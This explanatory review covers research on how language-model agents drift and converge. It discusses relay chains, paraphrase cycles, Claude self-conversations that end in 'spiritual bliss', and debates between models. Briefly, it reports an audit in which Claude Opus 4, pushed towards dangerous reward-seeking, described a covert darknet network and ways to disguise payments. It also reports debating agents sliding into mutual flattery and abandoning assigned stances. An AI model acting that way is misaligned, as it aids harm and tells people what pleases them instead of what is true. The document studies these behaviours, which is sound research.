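Strength depends only on the slope, so it can be high even when the texts have not converged. If the final scores were random and unrelated to the initial ones, the slope would be near 0 and the strength near 1. The spread of the final scores therefore matters too. For toxicity, they formed a narrow peak around zero, which is what a real attractor should produce. For positivity, texts from the two Llama 3 models ended in two separate clusters. A straight line with a slope below 1 has only one fixed point, which could fall between the clusters, where few texts ended.

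### Looser instructions, stronger attraction

Attraction was weakest when agents rephrased the text, stronger when they took inspiration from it and strongest when they continued it. The difference between "continue" and "rephrase" was probably between 0.22 and 0.42 (95 per cent credible interval). These instructions differ in more than the freedom they allow, so Perez and colleagues also told Llama 3 8B to make changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". Attraction again grew with freedom, except for length, which an instruction to make minor changes hardly restricts.

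Toxicity had a stronger attractor than positivity, difficulty or length, and its attraction strength exceeded that of length by between 0.24 and 0.47. Developers fine-tune models to avoid toxic language, and a comparison of Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B before and after such fine-tuning suggested that it strengthens the attraction. The attractor's position hardly changed, however, so the models probably leaned towards mild language even before fine-tuning.

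A test of one reply can miss these effects. In one comparison, Mistral 7B wrote less toxic text than Llama 3 8B at the first step, but after nine generations Llama's text was much less toxic than Mistral's. When the two models took turns in one chain, the chain's attractor was often, but not always, between their separate attractors.

If wording affects attraction this much, experimenters can partly determine a result by choosing the instruction. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) makes this objection to simulations of human society with language models, after an audit of 576 of them. One of its tests repeats a telephone game by Liu and colleagues (2025), who had told their agents to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". The replication ran each of 20 seed texts five times through chains of 15 GPT-3.5 agents, making 100 chains for each of three instructions. One group of agents received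 the original instruction, another was told simply to relay the message, and the third was told to be as inaccurate as possible.

The meaning of the messages decayed significantly faster when agents were not told to be accurate, so the high fidelity in the original experiment was largely due to that instruction. The paper's introduction lists message decay among the effects that vanish or reverse under better controls, but its results show faster decay. The paper also reports no significant difference between agents that simply relayed the message and agents told to be inaccurate. The p-value was 0.079, so this is weak evidence that the two groups behaved alike.

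The critique in *The PIMMUR Principles* applies only partly to Perez and colleagues. The paper did not rerun their chains, and it exempts studies that examine how groups of machines behave and make no claim about people. It does object that their agents merely paraphrase and have no lasting memory, which would matter if the chains were a model of human rumour. The two papers agree on the effect of instructions. A rate of drift measured in a chain depends on both the model and the instruction, and a different instruction could change it considerably.

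### What newer models lose and keep

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains with Gemini 3.0 Flash. They marked 26 details in a 195-word news article about library renovations and passed it through 100 agents, repeating the chain 100 times. On average, 8.8 details survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the number of details levelled off and the text settled at about 50 words. The name of the city always survived, but hedges, quotations and percentages usually disappeared within a few steps. A councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase" could therefore become a plain assertion or be dropped.

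The final texts still had an embedding similarity of about 0.78 to the original. As in the village fair example, comparing overall meaning does little to reveal that most of the facts are missing.

Each agent was instructed to share "the important parts", so the shortening is partly a result of following instructions and is hard to count as drift. But the instruction didn't specify which parts were important, so the tendency to keep places rather than hedges came from the model.

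The result of a second experiment resembles an attractor more closely. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten texts with the same content about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a certainty scale from 0 to 10, the texts began between 2.4 and 7.2, and all were near 4.4 by the end of the chain. A reader of the final text could learn almost nothing about how sure the original writer had been.

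Emotion did not converge in this way. Five versions of a post about a new job started at different emotional intensities on a seven-point scale. All five had become calmer after 100 steps, but their levels still differed. The medium version scored 3.2, the strongly emotional one 1.5 and the most extreme one 3.7. Convergence in one property therefore shouldn't be assumed for others without a test.

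A capable model can keep almost every fact when agents are told to keep everything. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, passed task briefs with 12 facts each through six agents and told every agent to reissue the complete brief. DeepSeek V4 Flash kept at least 97.3 per cent of the facts in each of five formats. It kept every fact when the brief was in ordinary prose and agents were also told to leave names, numbers and codes unchanged. Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model, kept between 61 and 82 per cent, depending on the format.

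Zeng contrasts the stronger model's result with work by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, in which accuracy fell from 90.7 to 22.5 per cent over five stages. Zeng thinks the results differ because agents in such systems have to transform the content rather than just copy it. Six steps are few compared with 100, and short, separate facts are easier to copy than a story. Still, in most formats the stronger model's small losses came at the first step and did not grow, which is evidence against the idea that every handover between agents must do damage.

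Faithful copying also preserves errors. In the small model's chains, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third step. The wrong name was still there at the sixth step in 83 to 100 per cent of chains, depending on the format, about as often as the right name survived in untouched copies. The later agents had no way to tell that the name was wrong. A single error can therefore make an account false, and later agents can keep passing on the false version unchanged.

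### Paraphrases that go back and forth

Some chains settle into a cycle instead of a single state. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences for 15 rounds, each time starting from the last paraphrase. Each new paraphrase tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. In one example, GPT-4o mini wrote that the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, "serves as a safeguard" in round 7, "acts as a protection" in round 8, and "serves as a safeguard" again in round 9.

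The researchers measured this with a periodicity score,

τ = 1 − (average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)),

where Tᵢ is the text at round i and d is the edit distance, the amount of editing needed to turn one text into the other, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A perfect two-step cycle scores 1. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5 7B 0.86. For comparison, the researchers put the distance between a text and its direct paraphrase at 0.68, which would correspond to a score of only 0.32.

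Wang and colleagues say the cycle occurs because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and a model that tends to produce only a few wordings is likely to return to A. Translating text into another language and back also produced cycles. When the model was given the previous version as well as the current one and had to avoid repeating either, the cycle lengthened to three steps.

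The cycle persisted when the researchers switched between four prompts or four models. Increasing the randomness broke it only when the output turned into nonsense. But at each round the researchers generated ten candidates and normally kept the most probable, which favours familiar wordings. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle.

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, found that the decoding method affects how soon a chain of paraphrases starts to repeat. They ran 50 rounds with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word or piece of a word. The same sentence then nearly always leads to the same paraphrase, so once a sentence recurs, the chain repeats itself. Most chains soon settled on one sentence or a short cycle of sentences. With random sampling, chains kept producing new sentences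 for longer. Whole paragraphs seldom recurred exactly within 50 rounds, although individual sentences within them often did.

*Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) describes a similar slowdown when a model repeatedly revises its own text, until it makes only small changes to the wording. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) cites earlier work on code, in which repeated rewriting could alternate between a few variants of a program.

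When a model alternates between two wordings with the same meaning, the narrative isn't drifting, but it may have drifted before the cycle began. In an example from Geng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B started from "We begin with a prologue" and replaced "we" with "the story" in the first round. From then on it alternated between "the story commences" and "the narrative begins". The loss of the first-person speaker is visible only when these later versions are compared with the opening sentence.

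### What a chain leaves out

Influence in a chain runs in one direction, whereas two agents in conversation keep adapting to each other. An agent in a chain can't ask the previous one what it meant, and the previous one gets no feedback on how its text was understood. Agents in these chains also have no lasting role to lose.

The chains also leave out history. Each agent sees only the most recent text, so a detail dropped at step 3 is permanently lost, whereas in a conversation it would usually still be in the context.

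Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, compared chains of agents with single agents on 56 small text-based games whose rules the agents had to discover. In a chain, eight agents each played one life and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. A single agent played eight lives and remembered all of them. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight lives, the chain had got about as far as the single agent had after four.

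Liu then varied what the agents could see. When each new agent received the complete record of earlier lives, it did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not in itself hurt performance. In another version, the players still had only a 300-character note, but its writer could consult the full record. This recovered 70 to 82 per cent of the loss in the games where the loss was greatest. Telling the writers to record their evidence or keep a structured ledger helped little. Some rules only become apparent over several lives, and a writer who has seen only one life and a short note can't work them out.

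These games test discovery, and retelling a known story may be easier, but Liu's results suggest that chains overstate how much agents would lose in a conversation with its full history in context. Chains better represent agents that work from summaries of summaries, as many do when a task outgrows the context window. However, attractors can form even with a full history, as they do in dialogue, where both agents can still read the opening message.

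## Claude models left to talk to themselves

The best-known attractor in dialogue comes from Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. For its *System Card* (2025), the safety report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic connected two instances of Opus 4 and gave them almost nothing to do. The instances discussed consciousness, thanked each other at length and often finished with spiritual verse, rows of emoji and blank messages. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. Eleven months later, it published a similar experiment with newer models, in which the bliss ending had disappeared but many conversations still fell into other kinds of loops.

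### From greetings to silence

The instructions were short and open, such as "You have complete freedom". The agents had no task, no characters to play and no user to help. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, and Sanskrit was common. The agents often mentioned Buddhism and other Eastern traditions but almost never supernatural beings. In a transcript that Anthropic presents as representative, the agents greet each other and suggest comparing how they handle uncertainty. Midway, one describes the exchange as an arc "from uncertainty to cosmic participation". Near the end, they trade folded-hands emoji, the word "Namaste" and stage directions for silence.

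Anthropic counted words and emoji in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average. "Dance" averaged 60 uses and "eternal" 54, and each appeared in at least 99 per cent of conversations.

Averages like these can hide an uneven spread. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per transcript, but only 16.5 per cent of the 200 transcripts contained it, and one transcript had 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 total uses. The word "consciousness" was much less concentrated, with no more than 553 of its about 19,000 uses in any one transcript.

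These conversations had no set theme or tone, so the move from greetings to gratitude isn't drift by itself. The change in the agents' shared account of themselves is a clearer case of drift. Early on they ask what they are, and later they write as if they know. One agent describes the pair as having gone from questioning their nature to "embodying consciousness", but they had learned nothing in between that could justify the change.

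In a variant of the experiment, the agents could end the conversation at any time, and did so after about seven turns on average. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically hadn't reached the spiritual verse, emoji or silence. These later stages therefore seem to depend on software that keeps prompting the agents for messages after they have run out of things to discuss.

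The bliss state also appeared in Anthropic's automated audits, in which a simulated auditor gives the model a task or role, sometimes a harmful one, and watches for misbehaviour. Opus 4 entered the state within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of these audits. In one, the auditor was trying to draw out dangerous reward-seeking. Opus 4 began with details of a covert network, including darknet nodes and ways to disguise payments. Later it wrote that by understanding the system "we've fulfilled its purpose", and it ended with short lines about emptiness and a gateless gate. These audits are stronger evidence of narrative drift than the open-ended conversations, because the assigned task gives a baseline for judging drift and the model departed from it without being instructed to.

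Changing the opening instructions made less difference than two Anthropic researchers had expected. In *Claude Finds God*, a July 2025 interview in Asterisk magazine, Kyle Fish, who works on the possible welfare of models, says he designed prompts to lead the agents as little as possible and found that basically all the conversations followed the same course. Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research team, tried to reproduce the "infinite backrooms", a genre of online transcripts in which Claude instances mostly produce dark prophecies in the style of a computer terminal. His prompts produced almost no prophecy and a good deal of bliss. But Bowman also reports that prompts can prevent this by steering the agents towards something else.

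### What "90 to 100 per cent" counts

Anthropic reports that in 90 to 100 per cent of interactions, the two instances quickly began to explore consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. This figure describes the topic of the early conversation, but some later writers have applied it to the bliss state. The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, for example, opens by stating that about 100 per cent of open-ended interactions between two copies of "Claude 4" progress into bliss. The name "Claude 4" also makes the claim too broad, because the experiment used Opus 4 and not Sonnet 4.

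Anthropic writes only that "most" interactions had turned to cosmic or collective themes by turn 30, which suggests that more than half of the conversations reached the later, spiritual stage. The exact share is unknown, and word and emoji counts can't supply it. "Love" appeared in 95 per cent of transcripts, but a conversation can contain the word without reaching anything like bliss. No single emoji appeared in more than 65.5 per cent of transcripts, and folded hands appeared in 42.5 per cent.

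### Later models and their endings

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company offered only to a limited set of partners, describes a larger version of the experiment. Anthropic ran 200 conversations for each of several Claude models, again for 30 turns. Each conversation opened with some variant of the instruction "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Researchers recorded each conversation's main topic, how it ended and how long it stayed substantive before it turned into repetition or noise.

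Consciousness was the main topic in 72 per cent of Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5 per cent of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Half of Haiku 4.5's conversations were mainly about the conversation itself. Opus 4.6 most often discussed which parts of the exchange were performance (46 per cent), and Mythos Preview most often discussed uncertainty (50 per cent).

The drop from 72 to under 5 per cent probably overstates how far the subject changed. Mythos Preview's uncertainty was mostly about its own experience. In one opening message, it asks the other instance, "What's your experience like right now?" and requests an answer that isn't rehearsed. In an opening message from Opus 4, it asks what kind of consciousness or experience the other has. The two questions are similar, but the conversations that follow can be classified under different topics. The attitude does seem to have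 changed, since Mythos Preview keeps questioning its own statements about experience, whereas Opus 4 tended to move on to affirmation.

The endings differ more clearly. Opus 4.1 finished 32 per cent of its conversations in spiritual bliss, and no model from the 4.5 generation onward did so. Sonnet 4.6 ended 66 per cent of its conversations by exchanging single emoji, and Opus 4.6 ended 57 per cent that way. In 55 per cent of Mythos Preview's conversations, the agents remained coherent but repeatedly discussed being unable to finish.

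In one of Mythos Preview's transcripts, the agents discuss whether their uncertainty is genuine or performed, write a sonnet together and then try to say goodbye. One agent promises to let any further symbol be the last word. The other thanks it for the gift, and a turtle emoji follows. The experiment lasted 30 turns whether or not the agents had finished. Opus 4 ended its conversations early when it could, so an option to stop might remove much of this drawn-out goodbye.

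Emoji use didn't change steadily in one direction across models either. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, Opus 4.5 averaged 0.2 and Mythos Preview averaged 37. Emoji went from nearly absent in Opus 4.5 to the most common way of ending a conversation in Opus 4.6. Older models favoured stars, sparkles and infinity signs, while Opus 4.5 and 4.6 used waves, thumbs up and smiles.

The tables of contents of Anthropic's later system cards for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026), Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) list no section on self-interactions. Their chapters on model welfare list interviews, preferences between tasks, and the emotional tone of the model's behaviour in training and use. The results for Mythos Preview may not hold for these newer models.

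### Why the two experiments' figures don't line up

The two system cards give figures for bliss of nearly 100 per cent, 32 per cent and zero. These figures count different things, as the table shows, so they do not form a single series.

| | May 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Opus 4 | Several, including Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview |
| Figure for consciousness | Conversations that took up consciousness, self-awareness or the models' own existence: 90–100% | Conversations in which consciousness was the main topic: 72% for Sonnet 4 |
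| Description of bliss | Gratitude, cosmic unity, spiritual or poetic language, emoji, silence | Affirmations in capital letters, infinity symbols, celebratory emoji |
| Blank messages | Part of the spiritual stage | A separate ending |
| Conversations reaching bliss | "Most" had turned to cosmic themes by turn 30 | 32% for Opus 4.1, none from the 4.5 generation on |

The 32 per cent figure for Opus 4.1 may understate how many conversations passed through the bliss state. In 2025, Anthropic described a sequence in which ecstatic language gives way to near-silence. In 2026 it sorted conversations by how they ended and listed exchanges of blank messages separately, so a conversation that went through bliss and then fell silent could count as a blank ending.

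Most of the 4.6 models' single-emoji endings were probably just long goodbyes, given their waves and thumbs up. A few might look like bliss under the broader 2025 definition, which also included communication in emoji.

Comparisons within the 2026 experiment are safer because every model went through the same procedure. The difference between Opus 4.1 and the later models is large enough that changing a few disputed labels wouldn't remove it. But Anthropic doesn't report checking the labels against human judgments, so small differences between models mean little.

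### Bliss in other models

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, also had models talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages. Four of the six models tested reached the phases of the bliss state: Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that bliss had disappeared in the 4.5 generation.

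The length of the conversations may explain the conflict. Anthropic doesn't define a turn for either experiment. If a turn is one message, the conversations of Lopez-Sola and colleagues were twice as long, and Sonnet 4.5 may reach the state later. If a turn is a message from each agent, the lengths were equal and the difference must come from something else, such as the prompts or the criteria for bliss. In either case, the result "none from the 4.5 generation on" was obtained with one procedure and one definition of bliss.

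Lopez-Sola and colleagues also tested whether these conversations affect what a model does next. They placed a finished dialogue in the context, then asked the model questions from two surveys of beliefs about the world or gave it requests from safety tests. The dialogues shifted the models' survey answers in consistent directions, so the drift carried over to questions unrelated to the conversation. They also raised the share of safe responses, which was highest after dialogues that had reached bliss. This gain in safety is harder to interpret, because a model that answers a dangerous request with a verse about oneness has given a harmless reply but may not have recognised the danger. Testing whether such a model can still do useful work would help to show whether it had.

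Other evidence suggests that where a conversation ends up depends on the model. Ko and Geiping found that self-play conversations with the same opening began in a shared region of the embedding space and then separated, with each model moving to its own characteristic region. Most of these conversations were debates between a supporter and an opponent, but the pattern remained when both agents were neutral discussants. Selected settings gave stable results over three repeats. This doesn't contradict the finding that several models reach bliss, because embeddings can reflect style as well as theme. Two models could both write about cosmic unity and still end up in different regions.

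### Small habits that build on each other

The writer Scott Alexander's explanation, which Bowman finds about right, is that fine-tuning leaves a model with a slight tendency to make conversations warmer, more curious and more open-hearted. When two copies talk, each responds to a message that already shows this tendency and adds a little more. Bowman says that repeating this 50 times produces "mantras and spiral emojis". As an invented illustration, if every message were 10 per cent warmer than the last, the warmth would be about 17 times its original level after 30 messages.

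Amplification explains how a conversation moves away from its starting point, but not where the movement stops. A quantity that grows by 10 per cent at every step has no fixed point to approach, unlike the texts in the chains of Perez and colleagues. Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, similarly objected that a mood that feeds on itself should become more and more manic, yet these conversations calm down. Fish added that one would predict ever deeper philosophy from the early turns alone, but the agents pass from ordinary discussion to speculation, then to manic joy and finally to a quiet emptiness. Fish was also surprised that this direction dominated so strongly, when Claude has many other small biases that could have grown.

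The forum post *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* treats each agent as having a hidden position, which it updates after every message from the other. In this model, each update increases some property of the conversation, and the drift stops when that property reaches its maximum, in the bliss state. The post suggests four candidates for the property: simplicity, self-reference, confidence and resistance to contradiction. Silence is consistent with simplicity, because a blank message is the simplest one possible.

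The later models help to distinguish between the four candidate properties. A single emoji is also very simple, and talk about being unable to finish a conversation is highly self-referential. Growing confidence fits Mythos Preview poorly, because its agents kept returning to their uncertainty. But with four properties to choose from, the hypothesis can fit almost any ending after the fact. It would be more convincing if someone measured a property turn by turn and used it to predict the ending.

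Some kinds of escalation can occur without mirroring. In a separate test, Anthropic had a user repeatedly send Mythos Preview only the word "hi". For about seven turns the model remarked on the pattern. It then began stories, fun facts or newsletters and made them more elaborate over the next 50 to 100 turns. One story followed eleven animals on a quest against a villain named Lord Bye-ron. Eventually the replies shrank to one or two emoji, or to "hi". The user's messages contained nothing to mirror, so the model must have been building on its own earlier replies, which remained in the context. However, the content differed from that of self-play. In a one-off test of the same kind, Opus 4 produced a fun fact for each number instead of spiritual verse, so a partner may still influence where the escalation leads.

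If amplification is the main cause, a newer model with a weaker habit should still reach bliss, but later. In the illustration, reducing the growth from 10 to 5 per cent delays the warmth reached at message 30 until about message 59. The result for Sonnet 4.5 in conversations of 60 messages would fit this if each of Anthropic's turns was a single message. Much longer runs with the 4.6 models would be a stronger test.

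### A trained character

According to the amplification explanation, warmth and an interest in philosophy are part of the Claude 4 models' character, and self-play exaggerates them. Training is the obvious source of these traits. Anthropic trained selected character traits into Opus 4, but it reports that the bliss state emerged without any intentional training for it.

This predicts that endings will change when training changes, and that the change can be abrupt. The 2026 results fit this well. Each model had its own favourite topics and emoji, and the swing in emoji between Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6 looks more like a result of particular training choices than of steadily growing ability. Anthropic considers it unclear whether such differences amount to personalities in a meaningful sense or are only trained habits of style.

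The explanation's weakness is that it could account for any ending, because every model has been through some training. Bowman points out that Claude models differ in their pre-training, fine-tuning and the weight given to each part of the fine-tuning, so comparing them is far from a controlled experiment. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that models from three other developers reached bliss too, which counts against a purely Claude-specific cause. Those developers may have trained for a similar friendliness, or the common cause may be the human writing that all these models learned from.

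### Nothing outside the conversation

The agents' lack of a task may matter as much as their character. Anthropic observed that every model lacked direction when it had no external objective. Some pairs invented a small project, but it faded within a few turns, and the agents then either signalled that they wanted to stop or began repeating themselves. Bowman similarly describes earlier models as discussing a given subject until it reaches a natural end, expressing gratitude for the discussion and then moving on into bliss.

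This explanation correctly predicts that newer models will still fall into loops, but not what the loops will contain. It also seems to conflict with the 13 per cent of audits in which Opus 4 entered bliss despite having a task. In the published example, however, the model declared the purpose fulfilled before it turned to verse, so it may have treated the task as finished and then behaved as it did in the open-ended conversations. One transcript can't show that this happened in the other audits, but researchers could check by recording when each task ended and when the spiritual language began.

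The explanations based on the lack of a task, amplification and the trained character can all be true. Small habits can grow when the models have nothing left to do, and training determines which habits they have. Together, these explanations account for why the bliss ending could disappear between model generations while repetitive endings remained.

### Preference or breakdown

The forum post also considers whether models enter bliss because they prefer it. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 transcripts of its own conversations, the model described positive, joyous states and recommended that the conversations continue. One reader of the post took this as near-proof of a preference. Someone replied that Claude probably has little insight into its own workings, and that calling a state joyful is different from steering towards it. The same system card reports a test in which Opus 4 chose between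 pairs of tasks, and writing a guide to building a cheap water filter was among its top choices. If such preferences guided self-play, the conversations might be expected to turn to practical tasks like this one instead of bliss.

In the variant with an exit, the agents usually left before reaching bliss, which is more direct evidence against a preference for it. Fish mentions that models may not want to reach that state, but considers several explanations open. Ending a chat after an exchange of thanks is also ordinary conversational behaviour, so it may not reflect any preference.

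Finally, the post suggests that bliss is a breakdown. Two identical copies may lose track of which is which, or a model may retreat into talk of oneness when it can't resolve questions about its own consciousness. If so, more capable models should end up there less often. Bliss disappeared from Anthropic's own tests, but the 4.6 models still collapsed into single emoji more than half the time, so a general loss of coherence remained. Confusion between identical copies should also be less common when an agent talks to a different model.

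## Debates between different models

Conversations between two different models can show whether each behaves as it does with a copy of itself and, if not, which one adapts to the other. Ko and Geiping studied this in debates with fixed topics and assigned sides, comparing mixed-play (two different models) with a baseline of self-play (two copies of the same model).

### The set-up

The debates covered 20 controversial topics, including the death penalty, tuition-free college, school uniforms and zoos. The system prompts placed both agents in an online discussion forum. One agent, the supporter, was told that it "intrinsically" believed an argument in favour, and the opposer was told the same about an argument against. After a neutral message that mentioned both sides, the agents talked for 20 turns. In a control version of self-play, both agents were discussants with no side to defend.

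Seven models took part in the mixed debates: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, Grok 4.1, Qwen 3.5 and Nemotron 3 Nano. Most are small, and all are well behind today's best models. Because of its cost, Claude Opus 4.5 took part only in self-play, for 10 turns.

The researchers turned each message into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average embedding for its topic. Without this step, two messages about zoos would lie close together no matter which models wrote them. A model's endpoint on a topic is the position of its last message.

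### Measuring who moves towards whom

Let s_A and s_B be the endpoints of models A and B in self-play, and let m_A and m_B be their endpoints when they debate each other. In an invented example where each endpoint has two coordinates instead of 384, s_A = (0, 0), s_B = (10, 0), m_A = (2, 4) and m_B = (5, 0). In the table, d(x, y) is the distance between points x and y.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
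|---|---|---|
| Pair contraction | 1 − d(m_A, m_B) / d(s_A, s_B) | 1 − 5/10 = 0.5 |
| Partnerward pull on A | (m_A − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) / d(s_A, s_B)² | 20/100 = 0.2 |
| Partnerward pull on B | (m_B − s_B)·(s_A − s_B) / d(s_A, s_B)² | 50/100 = 0.5 |
| Dominance of A over B | pull on B − pull on A | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| Off-axis drift of A | distance of m_A from the line through s_A and s_B, divided by d(s_A, s_B) | 4/10 = 0.4 |

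A contraction of 0.5 means that debating each other halved the distance between the models. Pull measures how far a model moved along the straight line from its own self-play endpoint (0) to its partner's (1). Model B moved further towards A than A did towards B, so A is dominant. Off-axis drift measures sideways movement away from this line. Together the models covered 70 per cent of the line between them, but the distance only halved because they also drifted sideways.

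The basin separation score measures whether different models' self-play endpoints occupy different regions, or basins, at all. For model A, let W be the average squared distance of its endpoints from their centre. Let D be the average squared distance between A's endpoints and those of the closest other model, over all pairs. A's score is D/W. Ko and Geiping treat values above 1 as a sign of separation, and all eight models score above 1, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini.

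However, this score can never fall below 1, because D equals W plus the average squared distance of the other model's endpoints from A's centre. For example, if both models have endpoints at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), then W is 1. The four squared distances between A's endpoints and the other model's are 0, 4, 4 and 0, so D is 2. The two models would therefore score 2 and pass the test even though their endpoints are identical.

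Grok, Nemotron, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus all score below 2, but this doesn't prove that their endpoints overlap with another model's. The closest model in each case was Gemini, whose tightly clustered endpoints lower the score. A silhouette score is more informative because it compares each endpoint's distance from its own model's endpoints with its distance from other models' endpoints. It runs from −1 to 1, and in a two-dimensional projection it was 0.066, which is above chance but small. The models' endpoints differ on average, but there are no clear borders between their regions.

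### Unequal influence

Across 17 pairings, the average contraction was 23.6 per cent. It was largest for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano (68.0 per cent), followed by GPT-4o mini with Gemini (52.7 per cent). Grok and Gemini ended 1.3 per cent further apart than in self-play, though the uncertainty range for that figure includes zero. The 17 pairings cover 16 different pairs because Grok and Qwen appear twice, once in each order. Qwen was dominant both times, by 0.23 and 0.26.

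These figures come from comparing endpoints topic by topic and then averaging. When the researchers averaged each model's endpoints over all topics first, contraction rose to 44.0 per cent and the direction of dominance reversed in 7 of the 17 pairings. They prefer the topic-by-topic figures because averaging first cancels out much of the movement. Even so, a small dominance value is weak evidence about which model leads.

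The next table shows each model's average pull and off-axis drift. The last column gives an estimate of the off-axis drift expected without a partner's influence. Ko and Geiping calculated it by replacing the mixed-play endpoint with the same model's self-play endpoints on other topics.

| Model | Partnerward pull | Off-axis drift | Expected off-axis drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 | 0.788 | 0.950 |
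| Nemotron | 0.588 | 0.871 | 0.866 |
| Gemini | 0.540 | 0.869 | 0.679 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.517 | 0.888 | 0.876 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 | 0.773 | 0.650 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.357 | 0.773 | 0.667 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.266 | 0.734 | 0.748 |

Overall, off-axis drift was only 9 per cent higher than expected, so most of the sideways movement could be ordinary variation between topics.

Pull needs a similar baseline, which the paper doesn't provide. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, three unrelated points tend to be about equally far apart, forming a nearly equilateral triangle. If a model's last message in a mixed debate were unrelated to both self-play endpoints, it would therefore be level with the midpoint between them. The pull would be about 0.5 and the off-axis drift about 0.87, even if the partner had no influence. Grok's values almost match these, and its contraction with every partner was below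 12 per cent, so its apparent movement towards its partners may be only variation between runs. Measuring the pull in a second self-play run would show how much of that movement is due to the partner.

The result for Claude Haiku is more convincing, because a pull of 0.266 means its last messages stayed much closer to its own self-play endpoints than to its partners'. It clearly dominated Nemotron (0.54), GPT-4o mini (0.51), Gemini (0.48) and Grok (0.26), but its lead over Qwen (0.04) was not clearly different from zero. Dominance doesn't imply agreement, since Haiku and Nemotron ended only 4 per cent closer together than in self-play. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest pull, but it debated only GPT-4o mini, so it may not give way as easily to other partners.

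### Habits that pass between models

The distances don't show what a model adopted from its partner, so Ko and Geiping had another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, score every message for traits such as agreement, flattery and meta-commentary (comments on the conversation itself). They then subtracted a model's average score in self-play from its average score with a given partner.

In self-play, meta-commentary made up about 33 per cent of Haiku's argumentative moves, compared with about 12 per cent of Qwen's. Models that debated Haiku increased their share of meta-commentary by about 15 percentage points on average. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the agents had tested their consensus or were "now reinforcing it". Gemini praised this as a "critical metacognitive insight" and began analysing the conversation too. Haiku's partners also adopted its use of bold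 type, its references to being an AI and its ways of ending conversations.

Agents picked up flattery from the models they debated. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini raised its partners' flattery by 0.12, Qwen by 0.10 and GPT-4o mini by 0.08, while Haiku lowered it slightly. When Gemini and GPT-4o mini debated school uniforms, their messages eventually contained almost nothing but compliments. An agent told to oppose uniforms had stopped doing so by then, so the debate had clearly changed in both theme and tone.

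These results support the idea of influence independently of the embeddings, but they don't show how lasting the influence is. An agent has to comment on the conversation to answer a question about it, so some of the transfer is ordinary responsiveness. If Gemini continued its meta-commentary after a new partner replaced Haiku, that would be better evidence of an acquired habit.

The debates also became friendlier whichever models took part. Average agreement, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 at the end, and the share of rebuttals fell from 16 to 6 per cent. The agents also sounded more certain, as hedging, the use of qualifiers such as "perhaps", fell from 0.39 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

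### Changes of stance

An agent can agree with its partner's last message without changing sides, so stance was measured separately. After every turn, each agent rated six statements about the topic from 1 to 5. The discussants without an assigned side settled at different levels, with Grok more supportive of the proposals and Haiku slightly opposed.

When the models were assigned sides, Gemini, Qwen and the GPT models tended to move towards neutral in either role. In some debates, GPT opposers changed direction and became more supportive. Grok kept a strongly supportive stance throughout. Grok's supporters and opposers could be close together in the embedding space while their stances remained apart, so a shared style can hide continuing disagreement.

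The questionnaire records an agent's new position but not the reasons for it, so it can't distinguish drift from an acknowledged decision to concede a point. Finding out how much of the softening was drift would require reading the messages in which it occurred.

### Whether the endpoints are attractors

An attractor should be a state that conversations settle into, and the evidence that they settle is mixed. For five of the eight models, conversations on different topics were further apart at the end of self-play than at the start. Conversations were also still moving away from their opening topic in the late turns. Style can stabilise while the content keeps changing. For the GPT models, Gemini and Nemotron, word overlap between consecutive messages levelled off at between 0.67 and 0.85, compared with around 0.2 for Grok and Claude.

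Twenty turns may be too few to distinguish a final state from a passing phase. A commenter raised this problem on the forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, which describes a separate self-play experiment. In one conversation that stopped after 30 turns, an agent addressed the other as a human near the end. Because the other agent replied with a question, the commenter suspected that this was a temporary slip and looked like an ending only because the conversation had reached its turn limit. This doubt is stronger for Claude Opus, which had only 10 turns in the debates.

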